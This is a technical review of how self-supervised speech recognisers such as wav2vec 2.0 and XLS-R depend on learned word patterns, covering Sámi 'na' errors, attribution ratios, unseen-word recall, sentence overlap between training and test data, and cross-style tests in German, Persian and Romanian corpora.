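Getman, Grosz and colleagues (2024) built the XLS-R system in *Exploring adaptation techniques of large speech foundation models for low-resource ASR*. They started with a Finnish recogniser, added outputs for the letters that only Sámi uses, and fine-tuned it again on Sámi. XLS-R's pretraining audio included no Northern Sámi. The large model trained from scratch on Sámi radio made 30% fewer word errors, so pretraining in the language probably helped a great deal, although the fine-tuning procedure also differed. Whisper's result isn't directly comparable because other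 researchers had fine-tuned it on 34 hours of spontaneous Sámi.

For the large model, continued pretraining lowered the character error rate by a relative 15% but the word error rate by only 3%. Many of the corrected letters must have been in words that still contained a mistake. Getman and colleagues suggest that the model had learned more about the sounds of Sámi but not enough of the language to get whole words right.

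### "Na" in place of "ni" and "no"

The best recogniser identified most letters fairly well. It rarely got å, ä, x or ö right, but these are not in the Northern Sámi alphabet and appear mostly in names and foreign words, so its training data contained few examples.

The recogniser also made an error that a shortage of examples does not explain. When speakers in the test recordings said "ni" or "no", it almost always wrote "na" ("well"), a common word in the training transcripts. Getman and colleagues concluded that it had developed a strong internal language model, which made it more likely to write "a" after "n", especially at the start of a sentence, where there is little context.

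The researchers do not report how many times "ni" and "no" occur in the test hour or in the training transcripts, and there may be only a few cases. Short words are also often unclear in spontaneous speech, so the vowels may have been hard to tell apart. But if unclear sound were the whole explanation, one would expect mistakes in both directions, with "na" sometimes transcribed as "ni". The researchers mention mistakes in only one direction, but they don't give the error rate for "na".

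### How a CTC recogniser learns to expect words

Some recognisers, including Whisper, have a decoder, which produces each piece of text partly from the text it has already produced. This is much like how a language model works, so it is unsurprising if a decoder learns patterns from its training transcripts. A CTC recogniser has no decoder and never uses its own earlier letters to choose the next one.

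However, it can still use the surrounding sounds. CTC computes the probability of a symbol at frame $t$ as $p_t(a_t \mid X)$, where $X$ is the whole recording. When the Transformer processes the vowel in "ni", it also has access to the preceding "n" and the words that follow. Fine-tuning can therefore teach it that the vowel after an opening "n" is usually "a".

An invented example shows how this produces errors. Suppose that "na" occurs ten times as often as "ni" in the training transcripts, and that a certain blurred vowel is twice as common in spoken "ni" as in spoken "na". When the recogniser meets this vowel after an "n", the odds in favour of "na" are

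$$\frac{10}{1} \times \frac{1}{2} = 5$$

or 5 to 1. Writing "na" is the best guess for speech like the training data, and fine-tuning rewards it. But if the two words are equally common in the test speech, the odds should be 2 to 1 in favour of "ni". The recogniser then makes a mistake because it has learned the word frequencies of its training transcripts correctly.

Yang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Context-Dependent Internal Language Model Estimation for CTC*, define the internal language model as an average over recordings:

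$$P_{\mathrm{ILM}}(Y) = \sum_{X} \Pr(X)\, P(Y \mid X)$$

Here $P(Y \mid X)$ is the probability that the recogniser gives to the text $Y$ for recording $X$, and $\Pr(X)$ is how common that recording is. The sum over all possible recordings is the probability of $Y$ before the recogniser receives any particular audio. Nobody can compute this sum, so researchers estimate it.

One way to expose these expectations is to silence a word and see what the recogniser writes. Das, Sunkara and colleagues (2023) did this in *Mask The Bias* with a sentence that mentioned the "republican main street partnership". When they silenced "street", the recogniser wrote "republican mainstream partnership", filling the gap with a plausible English word. It used CTC to produce its output, but it had been trained jointly with a decoder, which may have strengthened the effect.

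Pretraining may supply some of what an internal language model needs. Huo and Dunbar (2026) examined the base versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 before any fine-tuning in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*. From the features of a single frame, a simple classifier could identify the word being spoken with just over 90% accuracy in the best layers. They then removed the information that came from the current speech sound and its two neighbours. Accuracy fell for words of three to six sounds, but in those layers it stayed well above what guessing the most common word would give. So each frame holds information about the whole word, not just the sounds next to it. This does not show that pretrained models favour common words, but fine-tuning could build such a preference on these features.

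### Integrated gradients and the attribution ratio

Getman and colleagues compared two parts of the network to find out whether sound or context had produced each letter. The output of the convolutional layers represents the sound in each short frame. The positional-embedding layer, just before the Transformer, combines information from neighbouring frames. In wav2vec 2.0, this layer spans 128 frames, or about two and a half seconds.

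They measured each neuron's contribution with integrated gradients, the method introduced earlier with the Layer Utilization Rate. A neuron's attribution is its change from the baseline multiplied by the output's average sensitivity to it as all the neurons move from their baseline to their actual values. For example, suppose a network has two neurons and its output is $y = h_1 h_2$, with a baseline of zero and actual values of $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 3$. The sensitivity to $h_1$ equals the current value of $h_2$, which rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, so the attribution of $h_1$ is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The average sensitivity to $h_2$ is 1, so its attribution is 3 × 1 = 3. The two attributions add up to 6, the total change in the output.

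For each letter $c$, the researchers added up the absolute attributions in each layer and divided one total by the other:

$$R_c = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{positional}} |a_{i,c}|}{\sum_{j \in \text{acoustic}} |a_{j,c}|}$$

If three positional neurons have attributions of 0.9, −0.5 and 0.6 for the letter "a", their absolute values add up to 2.0. If three acoustic neurons have attributions of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, theirs add up to 1.0, and the ratio is 2. The researchers take a ratio of 1 to mean that the positional layer adds nothing to the acoustic features, and a ratio of 2 to mean that context and sound matter equally. They take anything above 2 as a sign that the internal language model is determining the output.

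The best model, which had continued pretraining, had an average ratio of about 2 for letters. The blank and the word boundary had the lowest ratios, and the overall ratio was just above 1.3. Letters such as "h", "i" and "n" were below 2, while several others, including "a", were above. This fits the errors, since the recogniser would identify the "n" by its sound and then add an "a" from context.

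In the large model trained from scratch on radio, the average was 2.7, and every symbol except the blank was above 2. Getman and colleagues suspect that this model had mostly memorised parts of the 20 hours of transcripts during fine-tuning. They argue that continued pretraining gave the other model better acoustic features, so it needed less context.

### How far the ratio supports the explanation

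The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the model had memorised its transcripts. The ratio cannot show whether it had, because context includes more than vocabulary. People pronounce a vowel differently depending on the sounds around it, so a recogniser that had learned nothing about words would still benefit from neighbouring frames. The ratio also does not isolate the effect of the Transformer, which comes after both layers and mixes information across the whole recording.

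The dividing line at 2 is also uncertain. The calculation ignores signs, so two neurons with attributions of +5 and −5 add 10 to a layer's total even though their effects cancel out. Layer size alone could also raise the ratio, because the positional layer in the large wav2vec 2.0 model outputs 1,024 values per frame, while the convolutional layers output 512. The comparison between the two large models is more convincing because they have the same architecture and were fine-tuned on the same transcripts.

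If the explanation is right, the model trained from scratch should replace "ni" and "no" with "na" even more often than the best model does. The researchers report these errors only for the best model, so this prediction is untested. A more direct test would be to remove most of the sentences containing "na" from the fine-tuning data and see whether the model recognises "ni" and "no" more accurately. Counting errors on words that never occur in the transcripts would also help test the explanation.

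Attribution methods can be unstable, as Getman and colleagues acknowledge. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base wav2vec 2.0 model nine times for each task, changing only the random seed. The nine versions had almost identical accuracy, at 99% or more. They then used four attribution methods to find the 20% of the input that mattered most for each version. Integrated gradients was generally the most consistent method, but even with it, two versions agreed on less than half of that input for most tasks, compared with about 20% expected by chance. These were classification tasks, such as identifying the speaker, and totals over a whole layer may be steadier than scores for single moments. But the Sámi ratios come from one fine-tuning run of each model, and need repeating before anyone relies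 on the difference between 2 and 2.7.

### Other tests for an internal language model

Getman and colleagues wrote that there was no reliable way to estimate the internal language model of a recogniser like theirs. Two other studies from 2025 tried to do so and reached different conclusions.

In *Regarding the Existence of the Internal Language Model in CTC-Based E2E ASR*, Zhao and Bell silenced random words in LibriSpeech recordings and measured the WER on the remaining words. If a recogniser depends on word patterns, breaking them should cause more errors in the words nearby. They first confirmed this with a conventional recogniser that had a separate language model. For every additional 10% of words silenced, the WER rose by 0.7 points with a weak language model and by 1.9 points with the strongest.

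They then fine-tuned a large wav2vec 2.0 model, pretrained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks, with different amounts of transcribed speech.

| Transcribed speech for fine-tuning | WER, nothing silenced | WER, 40% of words silenced | Average rise per 10% silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 14.20% | 25.62% | 2.9 points |
| 100 hours | 6.67% | 14.12% | 1.9 points |
| 320 hours | 4.79% | 7.97% | 0.8 points |
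| 640 hours | 4.60% | 7.47% | 0.7 points |
| 960 hours | 4.34% | 7.05% | 0.7 points |

Zhao and Bell expected more transcripts to produce a stronger internal language model and therefore a steeper rise. They found the opposite and concluded that there was no strong evidence that recognisers trained only with CTC have an internal language model.

The 10-hour and 100-hour results are the most relevant to Sámi, which has 20 hours of transcripts, but they are harder to interpret. A recogniser with little fine-tuning may depend heavily on neighbouring words because it has memorised common phrases, as Getman and colleagues suspect. Or it may be worse at recognising sounds, so that any disturbance affects it more. Zhao and Bell's method can identify a stronger internal language model only when the acoustic side is at least as good, which isn't the case here. The pattern is also less regular in relative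 terms. Silencing 40% of the words raised the WER by 80% with 10 hours of transcripts, 112% with 100 hours and 62% with 960 hours.

Training with a decoder had a clearer effect. The rise per 10% silenced was 0.7 points for a Transformer trained from scratch with CTC alone and 1.1 points for a similar model trained jointly with a decoder, even when that model used only its CTC output. This suggests that the effect may be smaller in a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned only with CTC than in Das and colleagues' "mainstream" example.

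Yang and colleagues reasoned that if a recogniser has an internal language model, removing it should help when the recogniser moves to a new domain. They took a supervised CTC recogniser trained on LibriSpeech and trained a small language model to imitate its average predictions. They then subtracted the small model's influence while decoding talks from TED-LIUM.

| Decoding method | WER on talks |
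|---|---|
| No language model | 18.7% |
| External language model | 15.9% |
| External, minus the average frequency of each symbol | 14.7% |
| External, minus a language model of the training transcripts | 14.5% |
| External, minus the best estimate of the internal language model | 13.8% |

Subtracting an estimate that took the preceding text into account gained 0.9 points more than subtracting average frequencies, so Yang and colleagues conclude that CTC does learn which symbols tend to follow which. On LibriSpeech itself, the choice of estimate made almost no difference.

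The two findings are less contradictory than they seem. Zhao and Bell fine-tuned and tested their recognisers on audiobooks, so the word patterns the recognisers had learned were mostly correct for the test. A weak internal language model could go unnoticed there and still cause errors in another domain, as in Yang and colleagues' test and perhaps in Sámi. But Yang and colleagues did not use a self-supervised model, so neither study tested one outside its fine-tuning domain. An experiment that did would be much closer to the Sámi case.

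### Prefix beam search and what it cannot correct

Getman and colleagues also tried to reduce errors by changing the decoding. CTC models often give the blank a high probability, so greedy decoding can leave letters out. Suppose the blank has a probability of 0.6 and "a" has 0.4 in each of two frames. Greedy decoding picks two blanks, a path with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and outputs nothing. The other three paths ("a" then a blank, a blank then "a", and two "a"s) all collapse to "a". Their combined probability is 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.64, so "a" is the more probable text.

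Prefix beam search, the standard form of beam search for CTC, would therefore write the "a". The researchers used it without any external language model, because languages like Sámi often have too little text to build a good one. It lowered the CER of all four models by 0.07 to 0.30 points, which was a small but statistically significant improvement. The WER improved significantly only for the large model trained from scratch, from 33.32% to 32.94%. The best model's WER went from 32.28% to 32.29%. In every case there were fewer deletions but more substitutions and insertions.

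Prefix beam search cannot be expected to correct "na", because it combines the probabilities that the recogniser has already assigned. If those favour "a" over "i", the search usually will too. The "na" errors come from output produced with this method.

Novosad (2026), in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, found a similar limit in a supervised English recogniser. The recogniser's lists of 16 candidate transcripts often contained a better one than greedy decoding produced, and always picking the best candidate would have cut the WER from 6.02% to 4.44%. But eleven selection methods, based mainly on the recogniser's own probabilities and features, gave no significant improvement. Scores from RoBERTa, a language model trained on text, lowered the WER on the harder LibriSpeech test set from 5.96% to 5.42%.

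Even a little text may be enough to improve a recogniser for a small language. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) describes 4-gram language models built from a median of only 3,213 sentences per language. They lowered the average WER of MMS from 40.1% to 34.4%, and two other CTC recognisers improved by 4.8 and 6.0 points. The text came from the same collection as the fine-tuning transcripts but could cover up to four times as many clips. The gains suggest that these recognisers had learned only part of the vocabulary available to them. That is compatible with over-tuning, since a recogniser can output a few common words too often and still misspell most others.

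For Sámi, however, a language model built from parliamentary transcripts would probably favour "na" as well, and could make the problem worse. Subtracting the internal language model might offset this. In the invented example, the odds were 5 to 1 for "na" because the training transcripts favoured it by 10 to 1. Dividing by that preference gives 0.5, or 2 to 1 for "ni", which are the odds from the sound alone. In practice, researchers subtract only a fraction of the estimate, and in this example any fraction below about 0.7 would leave "na" ahead.

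Das and colleagues tested this kind of subtraction without any text from the new domain. They built their external language model from the recogniser's own training transcripts. They also scored the recogniser on unseen words with F1, which is 100 if it writes every unseen word correctly and never writes one in the wrong place.

| Test speech | Measure | No language model | Language model from training transcripts | Same, minus internal language model |
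|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, easier set | WER | 4.0% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| | F1 on unseen words | 30.7 | 36.6 | 45.8 |
| European Parliament | WER | 9.9% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| | F1 on unseen words | 31.7 | 26.2 | 34.4 |

On parliamentary speech, the language model improved the WER but made the recogniser worse at unseen words, and the subtraction more than reversed that loss. The parliamentary result may be partly chance, because that test contained only 52 unseen words, compared with 232 in the audiobook test. Das and colleagues' recogniser had also been trained with a decoder, which strengthens the internal language model according to Zhao and Bell's measurements, so the same correction might help the Sámi recogniser less.

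## German and Persian: measuring how far a recogniser depends on familiar words

Researchers found the "na" errors in Northern Sámi by reading the recogniser's output. Two tests can detect a dependence on familiar words without that reading. One measures accuracy on unseen words, which never occur in the fine-tuning transcripts. The other measures accuracy on sentences that are absent from those transcripts, even if all their words are familiar.

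### Unseen-word rate and recall

The unseen-word rate is the share of the test vocabulary that does not appear in the training transcripts. Samin, Kobir and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating self-supervised, weakly supervised and fully supervised training approaches*, calculated it for 13 kinds of Bangla speech from YouTube. Their audiobook recordings contained 2,339 different words, 406 of which did not appear in the transcripts of their main corpus, so the rate was 17.4%.

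This method counts each distinct word once. Other researchers count every occurrence, which usually gives a much lower rate of unfamiliar words because the most frequent words are nearly always familiar. The rate also depends on the amount of test speech. The 13 Bangla collections have an average rate of about 18%, but the rate for all the recordings together is 30.8%, because common words occur in most of the collections and count only once in the total, while a rare word may occur in just one.

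A high unseen-word rate does not necessarily mean a high WER. Samin and colleagues fine-tuned XLS-R on 200 hours of mostly read Bangla speech and decoded greedily. Medical talk shows had the highest unseen-word rate (34.5%) and a WER of 42.4%. Children's cartoons had half that rate (17.2%) but a higher WER (54.2%). Biographies had a similar rate (18.3%) but the lowest WER of all (28.3%). The biographies were read aloud, so style and sound quality probably mattered more than vocabulary.

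Unseen-word recall measures what the recogniser does with these words:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{unseen words written correctly}}{\text{unseen words spoken}}$$

Precision is the share of unseen words in the output that the speaker actually said. *Word-level Speech Recognition with a Letter to Word Encoder* (2019) describes how to count these words by aligning the output with the reference transcript, as for WER.

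A recogniser can have a low WER and still get most unseen words wrong. Suppose a test contains 1,000 words, 20 of them unseen, and a recogniser gets 30 of the 980 familiar words and 18 of the 20 unseen words wrong. Its WER is 48 / 1,000, or 4.8%, but its unseen-word recall is only 2 / 20, or 10%. A second recogniser makes the same 30 errors on familiar words but gets half of the unseen words right. Its recall is five times as high, at 50%, but its WER is only 0.8 percentage points lower, at 4.0%. Errors on unseen words can matter a great deal to users because these words are often names and technical terms.

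Qu, Weber and Wermter (2023), in *Emphasizing Unseen Words*, found a more extreme case in a supervised recogniser trained on LibriSpeech. They picked 100 words that occur in TED talks but not in LibriSpeech's audiobooks, and tested the recogniser on 2.8 hours of talks containing them. The WER was 15.33%, respectable for an unfamiliar domain, but recall on the 100 unseen words was only 1.37%.

### Half of the unseen German words

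Wirth and Peinl (2022), in *ASR in German*, tested six German recognisers on varied recordings, including audiobooks, political speeches and TED talks. They used no external language model. Only one of the six, a version of XLSR-53 fine-tuned on Common Voice, was self-supervised.

| Recogniser | Words in training vocabulary | Unseen words in the tests | Unseen words written correctly | Average WER |
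|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 (self-supervised) | 210,407 | 32,972 | 52% | 18.6% |
| Quartznet | 210,407 | 32,972 | 45% | 23.2% |
| Citrinet | 467,740 | 15,836 | 47% | 12.8% |
| Conformer CTC | 467,740 | 15,836 | 50% | 13.2% |
| ContextNet | 467,740 | 15,836 | 50% | 12.5% |
| Conformer Transducer | 467,740 | 15,836 | 53% | 11.0% |

The wav2vec 2.0 recogniser had the second-worst WER but came second on unseen words. However, its 52% and the Conformer Transducer's 53% were measured on different sets of words. The four recognisers with the larger vocabulary had also trained on transcripts of audiobooks and European Parliament speeches. Those transcripts contained thousands of the 32,972 words unseen for wav2vec 2.0, probably the more common and easier ones. The 15,836 words that remained unseen for the four recognisers are likely to be rarer.

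Suppose the larger set contains all 15,836 words of the smaller one, and wav2vec 2.0 got 40% of those words right and 63% of the other 17,136. Its overall score would still be 52%, but it would be far behind the Conformer Transducer on the words that both had to guess. Scoring all six recognisers on the same 15,836 words would settle this.

Quartznet is the only fair comparison in the table, because it had the same training vocabulary. It was seven points worse than wav2vec 2.0, but it has only 19 million parameters and wav2vec 2.0 has 317 million, so size may explain the difference just as well as self-supervised pretraining does.

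The German scores are also far above the 1.37% that Qu and colleagues found in English. German spelling is more regular, and many of the unseen words are presumably compounds or inflected forms of familiar ones. Qu and colleagues chose words that are common in modern talks but missing from old books, so their list may contain more names and recent coinages. The true German scores may be somewhat higher, because a misspelling in a reference transcript can count as an unseen word that no recogniser should write. Wirth and Peinl checked 2,000 recordings that all six recognisers had got wrong and attributed about 18% of the errors to faulty reference transcripts.

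Some recognisers also learned errors from their training transcripts. The European Parliament transcripts sometimes begin with "Herr Präsident" ("Mr President") where the speaker did not say it. Recognisers trained on them regularly added the phrase to the start of other speakers' sentences, mainly in recordings that sounded similar to the parliamentary ones, such as TED talks. The wav2vec 2.0 recogniser did not do this. Wirth and Peinl observe that it stays very close to the sounds spoken, but it had never trained on the faulty transcripts, so this result is weak evidence about self-supervised models in general.

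### Sentences that occur in both training and test data

Crowd-sourced corpora often contain many recordings of the same sentence by different people. If developers split such a corpus at random, many test sentences also occur in the training transcripts, and a recogniser can score well by remembering them. In *Robustness of end-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition Models*, Agarwal and Zesch (2020) measured this effect on DeepSpeech, a supervised recogniser, with three German corpora. For each corpus, they trained it once on a random split and once on a split with no sentences shared between the training and test sets, using the same amount of data both times.

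| Corpus | Total speech | Speech counting each sentence once | WER, random division | WER, no shared sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUDA-De | 184 h | 7 h | 14.9% | 66.9% |
| Common Voice | 321 h | 24 h | 26.8% | 43.9% |
| M-AILABS | 233 h | 233 h | 17.5% | 17.1% |

M-AILABS has no repeated sentences, so its WER barely changed. WER changed most for TUDA-De, which contains five microphone recordings of every sentence and only seven hours of distinct material. The recogniser trained on it had apparently memorised much of its text.

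The higher WER for Common Voice, 43.9% on new sentences, seems realistic. The recogniser trained on a random split of the corpus had almost the same WER on M-AILABS, 43.7%.

Keeping training and test sentences separate is not enough. M-AILABS has only about five speakers, and testing on new voices raised the WER from 17.8% to 72.1%. In a further experiment on 88 hours of TUDA-De, however, sharing sentences between the training and test sets lowered the WER more than sharing microphones did. The WER was 53.1% with new microphones, 73.8% with new sentences and 77.4% with both.

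The problem also affects collections of unusual speech, where recordings are scarce. According to *Exploiting Cross Domain Acoustic-to-articulatory Inverted Features For Disordered Speech Recognition* (2022), the training and test data it uses from TORGO share half of their spoken content. TORGO contains speech by people with dysarthria, a condition that impairs control of the muscles used in speaking.

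### Neyshekar

A Persian corpus released in September 2026 can be used to look for the same effect in self-supervised models. *Neyshekar* (Amirivojdan, Nadiri and colleagues, 2026) describes 99 hours of sentences read aloud by 190 people. Language models wrote 82% of the sentences, which people then reviewed. No speaker appears in both the training and test data, but 63.8% of the 2,149 test clips repeat a sentence from the training transcripts, so the paper also reports results on the other 777 clips.

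They fine-tuned XLS-R and the small version of Whisper on 32 hours of either Neyshekar or Persian Common Voice, with three random seeds each. They also tested MMS and the large version of Whisper without further training. MMS had already been fine-tuned for recognition and used a Persian adapter. The last column gives results on PSRB, an independent sample of 344 clips from varied sources and recording conditions. All models used greedy decoding.

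| Recogniser | Fine-tuning data | WER, full test | WER, new sentences only | WER, Common Voice | WER, independent speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R (self-supervised) | Common Voice | 45.1% | 44.2% | 48.4% | 64.5% |
| XLS-R (self-supervised) | Neyshekar | 33.6% | 32.5% | 42.6% | 56.5% |
| MMS (self-supervised) | None added | 23.1% | 21.7% | 28.8% | 45.1% |
| Whisper small (supervised) | Common Voice | 27.0% | 25.0% | 31.2% | 51.6% |
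| Whisper small (supervised) | Neyshekar | 17.6% | 15.9% | 31.1% | 43.4% |
| Whisper large-v3 (supervised) | None added | 19.9% | 18.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |

Every recogniser did better on the new sentences, including those that had not trained on Neyshekar, so the 777 clips must be easier for some reason other than that training. Amirivojdan and colleagues warn that these clips differ from the rest in length, vocabulary and formality, and they did not build a balanced sample.

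Comparison with the recognisers trained on Common Voice can avoid this problem. If remembering sentences from training had helped the Neyshekar-trained XLS-R, its lead over the Common Voice version should shrink on new sentences. Its lead was 11.6 points on the full test and 11.7 on the new sentences. The corresponding lead for Whisper shrank slightly, from 9.5 points to 9.1, but grew in relative terms. These results show no sign of the large effect found in German.

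This comparison may understate the effect, because the 63.8% refers to the full 92-hour training set, and a 32-hour subset contains fewer of the test sentences. But the researchers also trained Whisper on different amounts of Neyshekar, with three passes through the data each time. With five hours, its WER was 32.5% on the full test and 29.5% on new sentences. With the full training set, the figures were 11.7% and 10.7%. In both cases, WER was about 9% lower on the new sentences in relative terms. Memorisation should have narrowed that difference as more test sentences entered the training data.

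The main reason is probably that Neyshekar repeats its sentences much less. Each sentence has 1.8 recordings on average, while TUDA-De has 26 hours of audio for every hour of distinct material. The Persian recognisers also began from pretrained models, so they relied less on a small set of sentences for training.

Even the new sentences are only a mild test of vocabulary. About 1.1% of the words in Neyshekar's test set are unseen, apparently counting every occurrence, or some 250 words. All of them must be in the 777 clips with new sentences, since a repeated sentence cannot contain an unseen word. If those clips are of average length, about 3% of their words are unseen. Amirivojdan and colleagues do not report recall for unseen words, but they do report that the Neyshekar-trained Whisper replaced or omitted 22.2% of the words in names, dates and similar expressions, compared with 15.2% of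 other words. XLS-R also did worse on such expressions.

Word error rate (WER) rose far more on independent speech than on new sentences. XLS-R trained on Neyshekar had a WER of 32.5% on the new sentences and 56.5% on the independent speech in PSRB. Doubling its fine-tuning data to 64 hours, with more training steps, lowered the PSRB figure to 45.4%. Replacing half of those 64 hours with Common Voice, another collection of read sentences, raised it to 49.3%.

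### From "al" to "mackelwaine"

The original wav2vec 2.0 experiments show how familiarity with words builds up during fine-tuning. Baevski and colleagues counted their large model's most common word errors after fine-tuning it on each amount of transcribed speech. They tested it on LibriSpeech's easier validation set without a language model.

| Transcribed speech | Typical errors |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | "al" for "all", "ar" for "are", "apon" for "upon" |
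| 1 hour | "fud" for "food", "heven" for "heaven", "bred" for "bread" |
| 10 hours | "feeby" for "phoebe", "cucombers" for "cucumbers", "the" for "a" |
| 100 hours | "phebe" for "phoebe", "minnitaki" for "minnetaki", "any one" for "anyone" |
| 960 hours | "mackelwaine" for "macklewain", "the" for "a" |

With ten minutes of transcripts, the model misspelled even the most frequent words, and wrote "al" for "all" 181 times. After an hour, the errors had moved to slightly less common words. After ten hours, small words such as "a" and "the" were among the main errors, along with names. The model wrote the surname "Macklewain" as "macklewaine" after ten hours of transcripts, "mackelwane" after 100 and "mackelwaine" after 960.

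Baevski and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes particular sounds easy to learn to recognise, and fine-tuning ties those sounds to spellings. Their results suggest why unseen words are a persistent problem in English. A recogniser can identify the sounds in such a word correctly and produce a plausible spelling, but the sounds alone don't show that "Phoebe" begins with "ph". A larger set of transcripts helps mostly by reducing the number of unseen words.

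A similar model with no pretraining, trained on all 960 hours of transcribed speech, had a WER of 2.8%, close to the pretrained model's 3.3% with 100 hours. The two models made similar kinds of errors, so pretraining did not remove the difficulty with names.

### Supplying new words as text

If a developer has text from the target domain, an external language model can supply the missing words. *A review of on-device fully neural end-to-end automatic speech recognition algorithms* (2020) recommends this for the names of people, places and music, and notes that a phone can build a small n-gram model for its user. The recogniser's internal language model still influences the output, however, and can favour other words over those in the new text.

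Hsu and colleagues decoded with target-domain language models throughout, but they reported only overall WER, so their results do not show how much these models helped with unseen words. Qu and colleagues also point out that most methods of this kind can only choose among candidates the recogniser has already produced. If no candidate contains the right spelling, the language model cannot select it.

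Qu and colleagues instead used text to make new training audio. They collected 100 sentences from the internet for each of their 100 unseen words and used commercial speech synthesisers to turn them into nine hours of training speech. Fine-tuning on this speech alone raised unseen-word recall only from 1.37% to 13.5%, while the WER on LibriSpeech's harder test set rose from 8.7% to 53.4%.

Three changes made the method work much better. The first was to mix real LibriSpeech recordings back in, at two parts to one. The second was elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the original task. The third was to multiply the training signal from the unseen words by 100, so that they counted for more than the familiar words around them. Recall reached 45.8%, and the WER on the two LibriSpeech test sets rose by a relative 7.8% and 4.6%.

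Recall can improve while the WER gets worse. A variant that gave extra weight to whole sentences raised recall on the talks from 1.37% to 41.2%, but it also raised the WER from 15.3% to 18.0%. Real recordings of the 100 words worked better, with a recall of 54.3% and a WER of 14.7%. These experiments used a supervised recogniser, and the developer has to know the new words in advance.

### Learning new words from untranscribed test speech

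Wang, Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues removed that requirement in *Learning New Words from Unlabeled Test Data in Automatic Speech Recognition* (September 2026). Their method needs neither a list of new words nor transcripts of the test speech. It combines a very large HuBERT model, fine-tuned with CTC, with an external language model such as GPT-2.

The method begins by looking for places where the two models disagree. For each stretch of speech, let $a$ be the spelling that the recogniser prefers and $b$ the one that the language model prefers, out of the candidates from beam search. The mismatch score is

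$$M = \log \frac{p_{\mathrm{CTC}}(a)}{p_{\mathrm{CTC}}(b)} + \lambda \log \frac{P_{\mathrm{LM}}(b)}{P_{\mathrm{LM}}(a)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the language model. If the sound makes $a$ four times as probable as $b$, the context makes $b$ 100 times as probable as $a$, and $\lambda$ is 1, then $M$ is log 4 + log 100, or about 6. If both models prefer the same word, $M$ is zero.

A high score suggests a new word. The system adds a placeholder for it to the language model's vocabulary, with the recogniser's five best spellings as equally likely candidates. It trains the placeholder's parameters and spelling probabilities and leaves the rest of both models unchanged. When a similar spelling appears in a later recording, the system tries the placeholder and keeps it only if it fits both the sound and the context better than the original word. The system refines the spelling with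 each new occurrence and can correct the first recording at the end.

Wang and colleagues tested this on audiobooks and on recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project, whose speakers have speech disabilities. For the Project recordings, they first fine-tuned HuBERT on about 740 hours of such speech. The table covers only recordings with an unseen word that occurs more than once in the test data, and it shows the CER on the unseen words alone. Unlike recall, CER gives partial credit for a nearly correct spelling.

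| Test speech | Measure | HuBERT alone | With GPT-2 | With GPT-2 and word learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, easier set | CER on unseen words | 18.1% | 18.5% | 16.5% |
| | WER | 5.2% | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| Audiobooks, harder set | CER on unseen words | 17.8% | 20.2% | 17.2% |
| | WER | 7.9% | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| Speakers with speech disabilities | CER on unseen words | 40.6% | 39.0% | 36.4% |
| | WER | 29.0% | 26.4% | 25.7% |

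On the harder audiobook set, adding GPT-2 made recognition of unseen words less accurate, as did adding the newer language models Qwen-3 and Gemma-3. All three improved recognition of these words for speakers with speech disabilities, perhaps because the recogniser's predictions of the sounds were much less certain, so context could help more. The language models were trained on general text, and training on text that matches the target domain might still bring a larger benefit.

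The abstract's best figure, a 15% relative reduction in errors on unseen words, comes from the harder audiobook set. It compares word learning with GPT-2 alone, so most of the reduction comes from reversing errors that GPT-2 had added. Compared with HuBERT alone, the reduction was 3% on that set, 9% on the easier one and 10% for speakers with speech disabilities. With Gemma-3 and word learning, errors on unseen words in the harder set were still slightly more frequent than with HuBERT alone.

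On the complete test sets, which include recordings without unseen words, word learning with GPT-2 lowered the WER only slightly, from 1.91% to 1.89% and from 3.49% to 3.41%.

The method does not help with a word that occurs only once, and it can spread a wrong spelling if the right one is not among the first five candidates. It also depends on the two models producing different outputs. If a recogniser outputs a familiar word with high confidence in place of a new one, as with "na" in Northern Sámi, the system may never detect that there is a new word to learn.

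## Romanian, African and Indian corpora: training in one style and testing in another

The Persian recognisers made far more errors on independent speech than on new sentences, but the independent recordings differed in source and sound quality as well as style. Researchers used Romanian, African and Indian collections from 2026 to train recognisers mainly on one style and test them on others, which allows closer comparisons. These studies cover self-supervised models and supervised Whisper models, which did not always respond in the same way.

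### Romanian news and four other styles

For *RO-N3WS*, Diaconu, Vînaga and Alexe (2026) collected 105 hours of Romanian television news from ProTV and Antena 1. They added about 21 hours of audiobooks, films, children's stories and podcasts, which they used only for testing.

Their self-supervised model was a base version of wav2vec 2.0, pretrained on European Parliament speech. They call the tests before news training "zero-shot", but the model had already been fine-tuned on Romanian parliament transcripts. The table therefore compares training on parliament speech alone with training on both parliament speech and news.

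| Test speech | wav2vec 2.0, before news | wav2vec 2.0, after news | Whisper small (supervised), before | Whisper small, after | Whisper large (supervised), before | Whisper large, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, ProTV | 27.7% | 9.8% | 31.6% | 4.1% | 12.3% | 2.9% |
| News, Antena 1 | 25.6% | 12.1% | 26.8% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Audiobooks | 40.8% | 25.6% | 40.0% | 18.9% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
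| Films | 75.4% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 43.3% | 27.3% | 31.7% |
| Children's stories | 54.1% | 33.6% | 41.1% | 21.1% | 10.9% | 14.0% |
| Podcasts | 36.3% | 22.8% | 31.9% | 14.1% | 11.7% | 11.1% |

Training on news reduced wav2vec 2.0's errors on every style, by 53% to 65% on news, 37% or 38% on audiobooks, stories and podcasts, and 17% on films. The Romanian parliament recordings come to about 89 hours from only 18 speakers, and the news training set added another 89 hours with many new voices. Any varied Romanian speech might have helped, so the gains outside news do not show that news resembles those styles.

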